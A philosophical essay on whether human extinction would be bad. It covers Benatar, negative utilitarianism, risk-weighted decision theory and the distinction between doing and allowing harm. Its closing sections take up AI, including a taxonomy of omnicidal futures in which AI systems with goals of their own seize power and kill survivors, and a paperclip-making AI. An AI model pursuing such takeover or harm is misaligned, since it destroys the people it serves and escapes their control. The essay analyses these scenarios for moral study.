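Critics object that Benatar judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different standards. If nobody exists, the absence of pain is good for nobody. He could mean that the world is better without the pain, but by that standard it is also worse without the pleasure. The judgments he appeals to also have other explanations, such as the demands of parenthood.

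Mogensen makes a different objection, which grants Benatar everything in the table. He imagines a man called Csaba and three ways things might go for him over two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | – | – |
| A mildly pleasant life | 1 | 1 |
| A joyful life with some suffering | 5 | −1 |

The mildly pleasant life contains no pain, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The joyful life seems better than the mildly pleasant one, since its much greater happiness in the first period outweighs a little suffering in the second. If so, the joyful life can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth putting up with some pain for greater happiness.

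According to Mogensen, Benatar wrongly assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. The pleasures in a life might give a person no reason to be born and still make up for the pains. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Benatar, because it relies on a judgment Benatar himself makes. But it does not show that Csaba's birth would be good, so it doesn't help prove that extinction would be a loss.

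Benatar's argument is about starting lives. Even if he were right, a life that was not worth starting could still be well worth continuing. He does not infer from his asymmetry that anyone may kill the living.

### Giving priority to suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Others developed this into negative utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness either contains. Popper later rejected that reading of his words.

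In 1958 R. N. Smart published what became the standard objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at some point, if only from toothache, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". Mogensen points out that animals suffer too, so killing only humans might not reduce total suffering. The conclusion follows more securely if the weapon kills everything that can suffer.

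*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own moral theory. Knutsson argues that people who use it to recommend traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, have overlooked similar objections to their own theory, though he does not deny that the original objection has force.

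Suppose 8.2 billion people live in a paradise without suffering, and their well-being adds up to 410 billion units. Someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with new beings whose well-being would add up to 411 billion. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Negative utilitarianism would forbid it if the new beings suffered at all. Utilitarians usually reply that killing would never have the best results in real life, or that people do more good in the long run by following a rule against it. Knutsson considers whether these replies are any more convincing when a traditional utilitarian gives them. He concludes that the objection that a theory could justify killing everyone is at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism.

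Knutsson is right that a horror of mass killing is a poor reason to prefer either traditional or negative utilitarianism to the other, since both judge killing only by its results. But he deliberately concentrates on the act of killing everyone and sets aside whether negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight in general. That question matters more for deciding whether being extinct would be better. If everyone in a paradise had one mild headache during a long and happy life, and they then died out as in the childlessness case, negative utilitarianism would imply that the empty world was an improvement because it contained no headaches. Traditional utilitarianism avoids this verdict, which is very hard to accept even though the case involves no violence.

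Some philosophers have tried to keep the priority of suffering without this result. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces the aim of minimising suffering with a theory based on needs, which does not require us to end all sentient life. Another option is to give absolute priority only to the worst suffering and let happiness make up for milder suffering, such as headaches.

### An hour of torture

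The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp explores this last option in an article first published in 2021. He asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth. To judge the value of what would follow, he borrows a test from the 20th-century Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis and imagines going through every experience, pleasant and painful, that anyone will ever have if the asteroid misses. Crisp says he would not choose to have all these experiences.

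His reason is that some pains may differ from pleasures in kind as well as in amount. Suppose you must choose between ceasing to exist now and living through an hour of torture by electric shock followed by as much pleasure as you like. Victims of torture often say they can't convey what it was like, and people who have been in agony find it hard to recall once it has passed. Crisp suspects that we think extinction so bad partly because we fail to grasp how awful such pain is. He concludes that it is "not unreasonable" to think that no amount of good could make up for an hour of it. If that is correct, it would be best for the asteroid to hit.

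The claim implies that if all but one of the 500 trillion people in Sagan's future had splendid lives, and that one was tortured for an hour, it would be better for none of them to live. There is also a step-by-step argument against it. An hour of torture for one person seems less bad than an hour of very slightly milder torture for a thousand people, and that seems less bad than an hour of something milder still for a million. After enough steps, we reach a vast number of mild headaches, which must then be worse than the original hour of torture. Enough pleasure can surely make up for mild headaches, so it can also make up for the torture. To avoid this conclusion, someone who agrees with Crisp has to say that at some step a barely noticeable difference in pain matters more than any number of extra victims. That is awkward, but so is telling the victim that other people's headaches would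 have been worse, so I doubt that either view is obviously right.

Lewis's test also puts all the experiences into one life. In reality, one person would be tortured and others would have the pleasures. This may make the torture harder to justify, since the victim gets nothing in return, but it also means that when the happy majority wish to go on living, they are not choosing to be tortured themselves.

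Near the end of his article, Crisp moves from which outcome would be best to what you should do. He admits that letting the asteroid hit would probably be bad for you and those close to you, but says you may well be required to accept these harms to prevent the suffering. However, you would be imposing the greatest harms on 8.2 billion other people, most of whom want to live. Even if you have a duty to accept a sacrifice yourself, that doesn't give you a right to force it on everyone else. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can dismiss this difference, but Crisp has argued only about which outcome would be best. He concludes that extinction might be good, not that it would be, and that philosophers should give the question more attention.

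### Harm to animals and nature

Someone who thinks human lives are generally good might still want humanity to go extinct because of what it does to other living things. In *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, a New York Times essay reprinted by Gulf News, the philosopher Todd May suggests that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He means "tragedy" in the theatrical sense, in which a character does great wrong but keeps our sympathy. Humans devastate ecosystems by changing the climate and taking over land, and they breed enormous numbers of animals for short, miserable lives on factory farms.

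May grants that humans bring things to the planet that other animals can't, including art, science and a sense of wonder. But he thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice even one innocent person to save the works of Shakespeare. If that is right, he reasons, human culture can't justify tormenting animals on the scale we do, unless the gap in moral status between humans and animals is enormous.

The comparison leaves out most of the relevant considerations, including the happiness of future people, which the total view counts alongside the suffering of animals. Anyone who agrees with May must therefore think that the animals' suffering outweighs the good in future human lives and culture combined. He may be right about that, but the Shakespeare example does not support it.

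How bad farm animals' lives are is itself uncertain. Knutsson reports scores from two experts, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10:

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |
| Dairy cows | 4 | 0 |
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Laying hens in cages | −8 | −7 |

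These are judgment calls, and Knutsson thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. The two experts agree that pigs and caged hens have bad lives, but they disagree about whether a meat chicken's life is worth living. That disagreement matters most because American farms produced nearly 9 billion meat chickens in 2007.

Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which human lives could be worth having even if meat chickens' lives are slightly bad. It measures higher and lower goods separately and always gives priority to the higher ones. The best human lives would then be so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. This is the reverse of Crisp's suggestion about torture, and the same objection about small steps applies to it. It also does little to address the case of caged hens, since neither expert thought their lives were only slightly bad.

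A simpler reply to May is that people could stop factory farming without dying out. He sees no reason to expect such practices to diminish, and thinks ending them would probably require human extinction. But people have ended other entrenched cruelties, and abolishing factory farming looks much easier than bringing about extinction.

Wild animals complicate the argument further. Over forty years, populations of land vertebrates have fallen by about 28 per cent on average, and those of marine vertebrates by 22 per cent. If wild animals generally have good lives, this is a great loss. But many species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce, and some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. If they are right, fewer wild animals might mean less suffering, and a world that returned to wilderness after human extinction could be worse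 for the animals in it.

Someone who values nature for other reasons will not accept that. The American philosopher Paul Taylor held that every living thing has moral status, whether or not it can feel anything. In a 1981 paper he wrote that, from the standpoint of the whole community of life, human extinction would probably be greeted with a hearty "Good riddance!" A community of plants and animals has no standpoint, but most other species would do better without us. Yet if every living thing matters, humans matter too, and the loss of humanity has to be weighed against the benefit to other species. We might also help other species in the very long run, because the brightening Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and only a technological species could do anything about it.

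May and Taylor could therefore disagree about whether the world would be good after humans are gone. Taylor might approve of a meadow full of parasites and starving fledglings, even though it might appal someone who cared only about suffering.

May distinguishes a better world from a permissible act more clearly than most. He says that asking people alive now to end their lives would cause great suffering to those with much to lose, whereas people who never exist lose nothing. But this reason may be too weak. If animals' torment would outweigh any competing consideration, as he claims, it could also outweigh the suffering of the last humans. To rule out killing them, he needs to say that people may not kill the innocent even to prevent greater suffering. May admits that he has no final answer to the question.

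### Partial reasons to go on

Even someone who rejects all these arguments about the present may have to accept that humanity should end one day. In *A good exit*, Handfield starts from the fact that the universe will not support life for ever, so humanity will go extinct later if it does not go extinct now. Unlike the pessimists, he assumes that additional good lives make the world better. He also assumes that it would be better for a generation not to exist if everyone in it would be miserable enough.

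Handfield then divides each generation's well-being into two parts:

w = p + s

Here p stands for private goods, which people produce and enjoy among themselves, and s stands for shared goods, which people gain when later generations carry on their projects. Lenman and Scheffler think a last generation would miss the shared goods.

Suppose a generation has private goods worth 30 units. If nobody follows it, it has no shared goods and its well-being is 30. If it has children, they will continue its work, which gives the parents shared goods worth another 15. But conditions are deteriorating, and the children will have private goods worth −40 and no successors of their own. Having children therefore raises the parents' well-being from 30 to 45 but lowers the total from 30 to 5. The parents have a partial reason to continue the species, one that arises from their own attachments, while the impartial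 reasons favour letting it end.

Handfield thinks our descendants are almost certain to face this conflict if they last long enough, because the Sun will eventually die and usable energy will run out everywhere. Hardship over the next ten or twenty generations is not enough to create the conflict, since later generations might flourish and make up for it. He therefore does not think climate change or the danger of nuclear war gives us an impartial reason to stop now. His argument seriously challenges the view that humanity should last as long as possible, but it does not support ending humanity soon.

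The summary of Handfield's paper describes "an impartial duty to extinguish the species", although most of his argument concerns which outcome would be better. In a brief aside, he supplies the moral premise needed to get from a better outcome to a duty. If creating wretched people harms them, and we may not harm innocent people for our own benefit, then it would be wrong to have such children and extinction "would be compulsory". This argument does support a duty not to have children, but it does not make killing the parents permissible.

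### Refusing the gamble

Unlike Handfield's last generations, we do not know that the future will be bad. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (published in *The Monist* in 2024), Pettigrew (2022) argues that uncertainty alone may be enough to favour extinction. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions only how we should choose between risky options.

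The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second option has an expected value of 50, so the orthodox rule requires her to take it. Yet it seems rational for her to prefer the certain 49.

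Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has developed a rule that allows this. It is called risk-weighted expected utility. You begin with the value of the worst outcome, which you are certain to get at least. You then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the formula is:

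u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function r represents a person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from 0 for an impossibility to 1 for a certainty. If r(p) = p, the person maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse and gives an uncertain improvement less weight than its probability. With that function, Sheila values the even chance of 100 species at 25, so she prefers the certain 49.

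We can apply the rule to humanity's future with some purely illustrative numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of long-lasting misery, worth −100, a 50 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 40 per cent chance of flourishing, worth +100. The expected utility is −10 + 0 + 40 = 30, so the gamble is better than certain extinction, which is worth 0. For someone with r(p) = p², the chance of avoiding misery is 0.9, which becomes 0.81, and the chance of flourishing is 0.4, which becomes 0.16. The risk-weighted value is:

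−100 + 0.81 × 100 + 0.16 × 100 = −100 + 81 + 16 = −3

Certain extinction now ranks higher, though only the attitude to risk has changed. The result depends on how strong the risk aversion is. With r(p) = p^1.5, which is still risk-averse, the gamble has a value of about +11 and survival ranks higher again.

Pettigrew's own model has much smaller probabilities and much larger stakes. The best future lasts a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, which is worth 10^19 years of extraordinary happiness. The worst lasts as long and is as bad as the best is good. He gives the best a chance of one in a hundred thousand and the worst one in ten million. He gives nearly all the remaining probability to a middling future and 1 per cent to extinction in the next century. You can give money to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation,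 which makes a painless extinction more likely by the same amount.

The Happy Future Fund is much the better choice on the orthodox rule, but the Quiet End Foundation is better with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. The best future is 100 times as likely as the worst, but this function reduces the best future's weight to about three in a hundred million and raises the worst future's weight to about fifteen in a hundred million. Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction. But if the best future contains art and science that are valuable apart from the happiness they give, and they make that future more than about 2.5 times as good, the Happy Future Fund is better even at this level of risk aversion.

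So far, this applies only to people who are that risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by imagining eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that three of them would rather go down than risk serious injury and that five would rather go on. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down. He concludes that when our choices could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Since many future people will probably be cautious, even a philanthropist who is willing to take risks might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

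Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion. At the end of the preprint he says he doesn't know what to make of it, and in the abstract of the published version he presents it as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for hastening extinction. The step from better to permissible rests on an explicit premise, that the morally correct choice is whatever the correct decision theory recommends given the moral value of the outcomes. This premise leaves no room for a rule against killing, an omission that is easy to overlook because the charity's methods are painless.

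### Whether extinction is one of our options

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply to Pettigrew in three stages. They first deny that we generally have to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They suggest that the leader should turn back because she may not expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases that Pettigrew's does not. For example, a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she does not know how cautious the patient is in general.

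Next, they argue that his proposal breaks down when our choices affect who will exist. Imagine that you could have a child in your twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or you could wait until your thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up loving risk. Either way, the attitude of the child you have implies that you should have made the other choice, because the cautious child's attitude favours the certain outcome and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also objects to the claim that respect for future people's attitudes requires caution on their behalf, and finds problems with combining those attitudes when the size of the population can vary.

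These two replies do not answer Pettigrew's first argument, since a person may be risk-averse on her own account. The third reply applies to her as well. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that someone who fears a miserable future can try to make it less likely directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. In the gamble above, suppose she could halve the chance of misery from 10 to 5 per cent. If the chance of extinction rises by those 5 percentage points, the risk-weighted value rises from −3 to about +6. If the chance of flourishing rises by 5 points instead, the value rises to +10.5. Raising the chance of flourishing is better whatever her attitude to risk, and in both cases humanity's future is worth more than certain extinction.

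She might answer that misery is harder to prevent than extinction is to cause. Pettigrew's figures give her some support. If both charities also spend part of their money on improving whatever future there is, a small improvement is enough for a mildly risk-averse donor to favour the Happy Future Fund, but a very risk-averse donor would need a far greater one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that trying to cause extinction would probably make misery more likely. People want children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement does not expect everyone to cooperate, so the realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as building weapons for a future war, burning fossil fuels hoping to cause a climate catastrophe, or rushing towards an advanced AI that might kill everyone. Any of these could fail to cause extinction and leave the survivors in a ruined or enslaved world.

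In the same example, suppose an attempt to cause extinction raised its chance to 80 per cent but also raised the chance of misery to 15 per cent, leaving a 5 per cent chance of flourishing. The risk-weighted value would fall from −3 to −27.5. By her own rule, the person who ranked certain extinction above the original gamble should not make the attempt.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that the rule can give odd results. Suppose there is one other inhabited planet, and there is a 30 per cent chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance that they all become utopias, worth +100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble is not worth taking for either planet. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a 50 per cent chance of becoming able to end civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting seems to make sense for anyone who thinks the gamble unacceptable, because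 it might let them prevent it on both planets. Yet the rule gives dying out now a value of −2 and waiting a value of −15.5. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule.

They do not claim to have shown that humanity's continued existence is better than its end. Their arguments do not rule out that extinction sooner would be better than extinction later if we could simply choose between the two. But people can only make one future or another more likely, and those who set out to end humanity could bring about the miserable future they were trying to prevent.

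## Judging whether it matters who or what causes extinction

Anyone who deliberately ended humanity would be to blame, whereas nobody is to blame for an asteroid. It is less obvious that the outcome would be worse. Suppose an asteroid and a deliberately released pathogen would each kill all 8.2 billion people in their sleep. The victims would lose the same years of life, and the same empty world would follow. Releasing the pathogen would also be a crime, which might make the outcome worse or might only make the act wrong.

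### Whether murder makes an outcome worse

Some people think a world in which a man is murdered is worse than one in which he dies of a fever at the same moment. He loses the same things either way, but the murder is also an injustice. How much the injustice matters in the case of extinction depends on what else extinction destroys.

Suppose a killing is twice as bad as a natural death. This doubles D, the loss to people alive at the end, but doesn't change F, the value of the human future forgone, because that future is lost either way. On the equivalence view, only D counts, so the pathogen case is twice as bad as the asteroid case. If F is included and based on Sagan's 500 trillion future people, it is 61,000 times the original D, and the pathogen case is only about 0.0016 per cent worse. The table repeats the calculation for some of the smaller values of F that discounting and similar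 adjustments produce.

| Size of F | Badness of the asteroid case | Badness of the pathogen case | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (equivalence view) | D | 2D | 100% |
| Equal to D | 2D | 3D | 50% |
| 10 times D | 11D | 12D | 9% |
| 61 times D | 62D | 63D | 1.6% |
| 61,000 times D | 61,001D | 61,002D | 0.0016% |

The factor of two is arbitrary, but the contrast does not depend on it. For the pathogen case to be twice as bad as the asteroid case in the last row, one killing would have to be as bad as 61,002 natural deaths.

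The difference could affect what a government does. Suppose it can remove either a 1 per cent chance that an asteroid will kill everyone or a 0.6 per cent chance that a murderous group will. An equivalence theorist who counts killings double should stop the group, because doubling 0.6 gives 1.2, which is more than 1. A further-loss theorist who accepts Sagan's figures should deal with the asteroid, because the extra badness of murder is tiny compared with the further loss.

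For a pro-extinctionist, the cause could decide whether human extinction is good or bad. If the future would be so miserable that its value, F, is minus 1.5 times D, the harm an asteroid does to the living, then extinction by asteroid brings a net gain of half of D. Murder doubles the harm to the living, which results in a net loss of half of D.

But suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either six people whom a murderer is about to drown or eleven whom a storm is about to drown. If killings count double, the crew ought to save the six, yet many people would save the eleven. Those people can still think murder is a far worse act than failing to rescue someone from a storm. The American philosopher Warren Quinn took a position of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thought that people have a stronger right not to be harmed by others than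 to be helped by them, not that doing harm has some intrinsic disvalue.

Equivalence and further-loss theorists can both accept that releasing the pathogen is a monstrous wrong and that an unavoidable asteroid strike involves no wrong, even if they think the two outcomes are equally bad.

### Reasons that depend on who acts

To explain how an act can be worse when its outcome is not, philosophers usually appeal to agent-relative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates these with a phone call. If you have a reason to ring your friend simply because the call would make someone happy, you have as much reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy it equally. That reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that she is your friend, the reason is agent-relative, because a full statement of it has to refer back to you. Thomas Nagel, who drew the distinction in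 1970, expressed this in general principles about a person p and an event A. The phone call gives two of them:

- Agent-neutral: if A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A.
- Agent-relative: if A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A.

A reason against killing can take either form. If killings are bad events, everyone has a reason to reduce their number. If each person has a reason not to be a killer, that reason refers to the person who has it.

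The two forms can conflict. An infiltrator in the group with the lethal pathogen might be able to stop the release only by starting a fire that will kill a thousand innocent neighbours. The agent-neutral reason favours the fire, since a thousand killings are fewer than 8.2 billion. Her agent-relative reason counts against killing the neighbours, whatever the group goes on to do. Someone who thinks this reason is absolute must forbid the fire even if humanity dies as a result. Most people who believe in agent-relative reasons would probably allow it, because they think the need to prevent a large enough disaster can override those reasons.

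The size of F makes that exception dangerous. Suppose the fire would kill a million people and reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only people alive now, it would save 8,200 lives on average, which nobody would think worth a million deaths. Counting the future people in Sagan's estimate as well, it would save 500 million lives on average. A further-loss theorist who recognises only agent-neutral reasons has to approve of the fire, unless she doubts the estimate or expects such killings to have worse effects later. Those who think the cause of extinction hardly affects how bad it is therefore have a greater need for agent-relative limits on how people may prevent it.

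### Releasing a pathogen and failing to stop an asteroid

The asteroid case involves wrongdoing if somebody could have prevented the impact. Suppose astronomers see the asteroid ten years ahead. A space agency could deflect it for 20 billion dollars, about 2.40 dollars for each person alive, but the agency's directors spend the money on something else. The directors have allowed the impact without causing it.

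The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He imagined that Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones means to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Jones behaves as badly as Smith. Frances Kamm replies that the two men are not quite equal. If we could revive the child only by taking the man's life, she thinks we could take Smith's but not Jones's. We can apply a milder version of her test to extinction. If finding a cure for the pathogen required people to risk infection, it would seem fair to make those who released it go first, ahead of officials who had failed to stop them.

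Quinn's account can accommodate both reactions. He thought doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that letting someone die without justification may be just as bad as killing them without justification. He compared this with entering a home without permission, which the police can justify more easily than an ordinary citizen can, although an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. The agency's directors have no good excuse, so having allowed the impact rather than caused it does little to reduce their guilt.

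The difference is clearer when the excuse is better. Suppose the only way to deflect the asteroid is for you to fly a spacecraft into it and die. Perhaps you ought to go, with so many lives at stake, but people would at least understand if you couldn't. They wouldn't understand if you released the pathogen to save your own life. On Quinn's view, this is because each victim's right not to be killed by you is much harder to override than any right to your sacrifice.

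It is not always clear whether an act does harm or merely allows it. Philippa Foot counted starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and removing an obstacle to it or failing to stop it as allowing harm. Releasing the pathogen starts a sequence, and leaving the asteroid alone fails to stop one. A saboteur who wrecks the spacecraft that would have deflected the asteroid only removes an obstacle, so on Foot's account he merely allows the impact, which is hard to believe. Fiona Woollard has revised the account so that it matters whose obstacle it was. The saboteur does harm if the spacecraft belonged to the people it was protecting, but he would probably only be allowing harm if he had built it himself and then decided to dismantle it.

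Jonathan Bennett, who hoped humanity would not end soon, thought none of this shows a basic moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. On his account, people do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would not. Almost anything the group did instead of releasing the pathogen would have spared humanity, whereas almost anything the directors could do would leave the asteroid on course. Bennett thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. If he is right, directors who could save everyone just by signing a form, but didn't, would be as bad as the group that released the pathogen.

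In a note to her 2017 paper, Finneron-Burns explains that she discusses causing and allowing extinction interchangeably. She grants that there may sometimes be reasons to think causing an outcome is worse than allowing it, but she does not find the distinction important in the case of human extinction.

She has a point where prevention is cheap. Each of 8.2 billion people could reject a principle that let the directors save their money rather than prevent extinction, just as each could reject one that permitted the release. With the whole population at stake, few reasons could justify either choice, so it will seldom matter that killing is harder to justify than letting people die.

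But Finneron-Burns's contractualism gives her a reason to keep the distinction between causing extinction and allowing it. A rule against causing extinction usually requires people only to refrain from something, whereas a rule against allowing it could demand almost anything of them. If humanity were slowly dying out, for instance, the second rule might require women to bear children they did not want. She would presumably reject that requirement, because she believes that a voluntary and harmless extinction would not be wrong.

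Large numbers don't remove the distinction between killing and letting die either. Kamm considers a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will hit five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, it wouldn't matter whether he diverted it, but she thinks he clearly must not. Similarly, if an asteroid will kill the 4.1 billion people in one half of the world, and a rocket could only steer it towards the 4.1 billion in the other half, it seems wrong to use the rocket.

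### Aiming at deaths and expecting them

The group with the pathogen wants everyone dead. Other people might cause the same deaths without wanting them, and many moral traditions distinguish between intended harm and harm that is merely foreseen. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers, one who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and another who destroys a weapons factory, expecting the same number of civilians to die nearby. Defenders of the doctrine think only the second bombing is permissible.

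A harm does not become acceptable just because the agent does not want it. The doctrine of double effect, as usually formulated, permits a harmful act only if the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the reason for acting is serious enough to justify the harm. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or burden themselves to reduce it.

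Suppose a laboratory releases an engineered virus to wipe out a crop disease, knowing that it will also kill every human being. The scientists do not want anyone to die, and nobody's death helps to save the crops. They satisfy the first three conditions of the doctrine of double effect but fail the fourth, since nobody would be left to eat the harvest. Almost any benefit would fail in the same way, because extinction kills those who might have enjoyed it, though an act that spares everyone something worse than death may be an exception. When extinction is certain, the scientists' act is almost as wrong under the doctrine as the murderers'. Intention matters more when extinction is only a risk, because an unlikely harm is easier to justify.

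Critics also object that it is hard to distinguish a means from a side effect. The paperclip-making AI would use the atoms in human bodies but gain nothing from the deaths themselves, so one might call the deaths a side effect. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this result by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something that will in fact harm them. If so, the agent presumes that they are available for its purposes. The paperclip maker treats people as material, so it falls into Quinn's worse category, unlike an AI that lets everyone starve because it has covered the farmland with solar panels.

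According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect, experiments by Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Someone who calls a catastrophe an "intentional omnicide" may therefore already have decided that somebody is to blame.

### When an AI system is the immediate cause

An AI system that killed everyone would resemble the asteroid if it had no understanding of what it was doing, and the murderous group if it understood moral reasons and ignored them. Most philosophers think that someone must be able to respond to moral reasons to deserve blame, and a system could be clever without having that ability. But even if nobody can sensibly blame the system, it would still differ from the asteroid because people made it.

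*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies possible disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, which leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. A scenario that fits more than one of the five categories goes in the first one it fits.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in their example |
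|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy, which stops producing what people need to live |
| States | A conflict between automated militaries escalates until it has killed almost everyone |
| Institutions | A company fighting governments attacks people everywhere, hoping to bargain for its employees' safety, and the bargaining fails |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity to end use AI to help them |
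| AI systems | Systems with goals of their own take power and later kill the survivors |

The categories cover every case, since either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. But the intention need not be to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a murderer whose attack also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too. A state that meant to kill only enemy soldiers therefore commits intentional omnicide if the war kills everyone. This may be a reasonable rule for courts, but it is less useful for judging how wicked the state's leaders were, because it puts them in the same broad class as people who hoped for everyone's death.

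The taxonomy is also of little help in assigning responsibility when nobody intends to kill. In the first scenario, companies replace workers with machines and voters accept the change, and no single decision is obviously terrible. Bennett warned against confusing "I could have prevented it, but I did not" with "I had nothing to do with it". These people could have prevented the outcome if enough of them had acted together, so they bear some responsibility. A regulator with power over the whole industry bears more of it than a single customer does.

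Developers may be responsible for what their AI systems do even if they never instructed the systems to do it. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person, because he lets the train continue to serve his own purpose. If he failed to stop it for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only be letting the person die. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps a dangerous system running for profit does the harm the system causes, rather than merely allowing it.

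A company may also release a system carefully and in good faith, and learn only later that the system is about to kill people. If the company can still shut it down and does nothing, has it killed those people or let them die? Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Nathan Hanna's argument that philosophers have trouble placing such cases between the two. The considerations that seem to make such a case worse than allowing harm also seem to make it as bad as doing harm, and those that seem to make it less bad than doing harm also seem to make it no worse than allowing harm. The company at least has a much stronger duty to intervene than a bystander does, because the victims would otherwise die from something it had done.

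Users can share the responsibility, and sometimes bear most of it. Someone who uses an AI system to help commit mass murder is a murderer, whatever the system contributed. The system's developer may also be negligent if it could easily have foreseen and prevented that use. Blaming one does not reduce the other's guilt, just as two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty of it.

Companies and governments that compete to build powerful AI may say that stopping would make no difference, because a rival would build the same thing. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Howard-Snyder thinks that Hans's readiness to step in does nothing to excuse Franz.

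The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect, because Franz intends a death, whereas a developer may believe that its own system will be safer than its rival's. A safer system would improve the expected outcome, which would be a reason to compete. But a developer that expects only to build an equally dangerous system first does not have this defence. It is also less certain that a rival would do the same than it was in Franz's case, since rivals often justify their own haste by pointing to each other.

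### How people judge different causes

No published experiment seems to have asked people to compare extinctions that differ only in whether nature, humans or AI caused them. Schubert and colleagues did not tell participants what caused the catastrophe, so some may have pictured an asteroid and others a war. They found that most people concentrate on the immediate deaths, but their results do not show whether those people would think the deaths were worse if they were murders.

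Experiments on smaller harms give some indirect evidence. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes one in which participants judged decisions by a human or an AI in two dilemmas. In the first, the agent can turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save several. In the second, the agent can save them only by pushing someone off a footbridge. On average, participants rated the morality and wrongness of the decisions the same for humans and AIs. However, they judged turning the trolley less permissible and more blameworthy for an AI than for a human. They made no such distinction for the footbridge.

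It is odd to blame an AI more for an act that is no more wrong. Participants may have thought that a machine should not make that decision, or they may have been blaming its makers. Either way, the result gives some support to judging acts separately from agents. It does not directly show whether people consider a death worse when a machine causes it.

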